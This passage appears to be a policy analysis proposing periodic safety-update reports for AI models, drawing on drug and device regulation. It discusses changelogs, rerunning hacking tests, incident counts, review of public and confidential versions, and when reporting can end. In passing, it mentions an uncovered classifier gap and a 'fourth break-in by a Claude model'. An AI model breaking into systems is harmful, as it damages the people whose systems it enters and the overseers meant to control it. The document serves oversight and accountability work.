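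A regularly updated dashboard works only for claims that can be measured reliably. Anthropic would have quickly noticed the gap on its contractor platforms if it had measured whether its classifiers were running on every platform, but it hadn't thought to check those. No weekly score can settle whether a model has hidden harmful goals. People may also trust a page of green indicators more than a report that admits doubts.

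Readers of a living document also need dated copies. Otherwise a developer could quietly soften a conclusion, and nobody could prove how it had been worded a month earlier. A fixed report has a coverage date and a person who approved it, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible.

### What an update would contain

The table shows what a short update might contain for an invented model. Its original card came out in March, and the update covers the six months to September 30.

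| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot and coverage date | Snapshot of March 2, used in the API and the chatbot. Information complete to September 30. |
| Changelog | July 14: new system prompt in the chatbot, to shorten answers. August 3: new hacking classifier, to reduce false alarms. |
| Tests rerun | Hacking test: 41% in March. Now 42% in the March scaffold and 58% in the best current one. |
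| Incidents and usage | 12 confirmed cases of serious misuse in 400 million conversations, after 9 in the previous 450 million. |
| Changed conclusions | In March: "little help to skilled attackers". Now: "may give them significant help". |
| Actions taken | October 6: stricter classifier for all API customers. They should also require a person's approval before the model runs code on outside systems. |

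Naming the snapshot would be new for many products. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers publish a list of which snapshot each convenience name currently refers to. Of the seven providers with a chatbot, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

The changelog should give the reason for each change as well as the date. Stelling and colleagues make this point about safety frameworks, where outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment unless the developer explains it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest comparing the number of changes a developer makes with the number it documents. A developer that made 40 changes and described 25 could at least disclose the total, so readers would know how many were missing.

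Rerunning the test in both scaffolds shows where the higher score came from. The model scored about the same in the old scaffold as it had in March, so the model probably hasn't changed. The jump to 58% comes from the better scaffold, which customers may be using too. If the developer had rerun the test only in the old scaffold, it would have missed the increase.

The rise from 9 incidents to 12 could be due to chance. At the earlier rate, the developer would have expected eight incidents in 400 million conversations, and chance would produce 12 or more about 11% of the time. The developer should therefore keep watching without announcing a trend. Readers could not make this comparison without the usage counts.

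The update could fit on a few pages, with links to the full results. If a section has nothing new, the developer would have to say so and explain how it checked, as drug companies do in their periodic safety update reports (PSURs). This makes it harder to omit a problem by dropping the section, but it also produces some of the stock phrases that critics complain about.

### How often, and about how many models

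Drug companies report on a product's safety less often as it ages, because each new period adds less to what they know. Age is a poorer guide to how often AI developers should report. Outsiders keep building better scaffolds and finding new jailbreaks, so a model's known dangers can grow as it ages, even though an old model usually has fewer users and newer models may make its abilities unremarkable.

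The interval could instead depend on risk, as it does for devices. A developer might report every three months on models that could help with severe attacks and once a year on the rest, and return to the shorter interval after a major change or a serious incident. In the delay model, yearly reports without triggers mean an average wait of about 212 days, which may be acceptable for a weak model with few users. But developers would have a reason to classify their models as low-risk. The EU avoids this problem for medicines by having regulators set the interval.

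Reports on single models are easier for customers to use. A customer with one old snapshot would otherwise have to search a company-wide report of nearly 200 pages for the few relevant lines. But reporting on each of Anthropic's 16 active models every six months would mean 32 reports a year, compared with two for the whole company. A company-wide report can also cover safeguards that several models share, and models that the public can't use.

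EU device makers can write one report for a group of devices. AI developers could also cover several models in one report, but which models to group depends on what is being assessed. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so one set of capability tests can cover both. Their safeguards differ, so a finding about jailbreaks in one may not apply to the other.

### Who sees the report and who checks it

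Developers will write cautiously about flaws they haven't fixed if the whole update is public, but customers need some public information to protect themselves. Most designs therefore have a public version and a confidential one, and the difficulty is making sure the public one gives a fair picture. Anthropic's public wording on how much AI had sped up its research, for example, didn't show how close its private estimate was to a doubling.

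The FDA's discussion paper suggests that a model developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about its model, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its "update notification commitments". Device makers would benefit from the regulator's knowledge of the file without seeing its confidential contents. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would persuade them to take part.

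Outside reviewers could compare the two versions and publish their opinion of the public one. If a 30-day review has to finish before publication, L rises from 30 days to 60, and the average wait without triggers rises from 120 days to 150. If the review comes after publication, the public learns of the findings sooner, but the first news coverage would rely on a document that no independent reviewer has checked. Scheduled reports could go through advance review while urgent findings skip it.

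Another problem is that device makers pay the notified bodies that review their devices, which gives the reviewers a reason to keep their customers happy. A regulator could assign reviewers or pay them from a common fund, but would need enough money and expertise to do it well. A cheaper option is to have outsiders rerun a random sample of the tests. They would miss some errors, but the developer wouldn't know in advance which results they would check.

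### When reports can stop

Under the simplest rule, the developer would stop issuing reports when it shuts a model down. But cloud hosts may offer the model for longer, as Amazon Bedrock did with Claude 3 Haiku, and customers who bought dedicated capacity may still have access. The developer may also keep using the model internally. Continuing the reports until the last known service closes would protect more people, but the developer would have to track services run by other companies.

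Open-weight models can never be fully withdrawn, because anyone can keep a copy. If developers had to keep reporting for as long as a model was available, the duty would never end. A small company or a university lab might be unable to afford that and decide not to release its weights at all. A developer could instead stop its scheduled reports once few people seem to use the model, though download counts are a poor measure of use.

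A developer could also end the schedule with a final report that lists unresolved problems, and keep the triggers in force after that. Some incidents are discovered only months later, as the fourth break-in by a Claude model was, and by then a short-lived model could already be retired. Publishing the discovery would still help people who run remaining copies or use a successor with the same fault.
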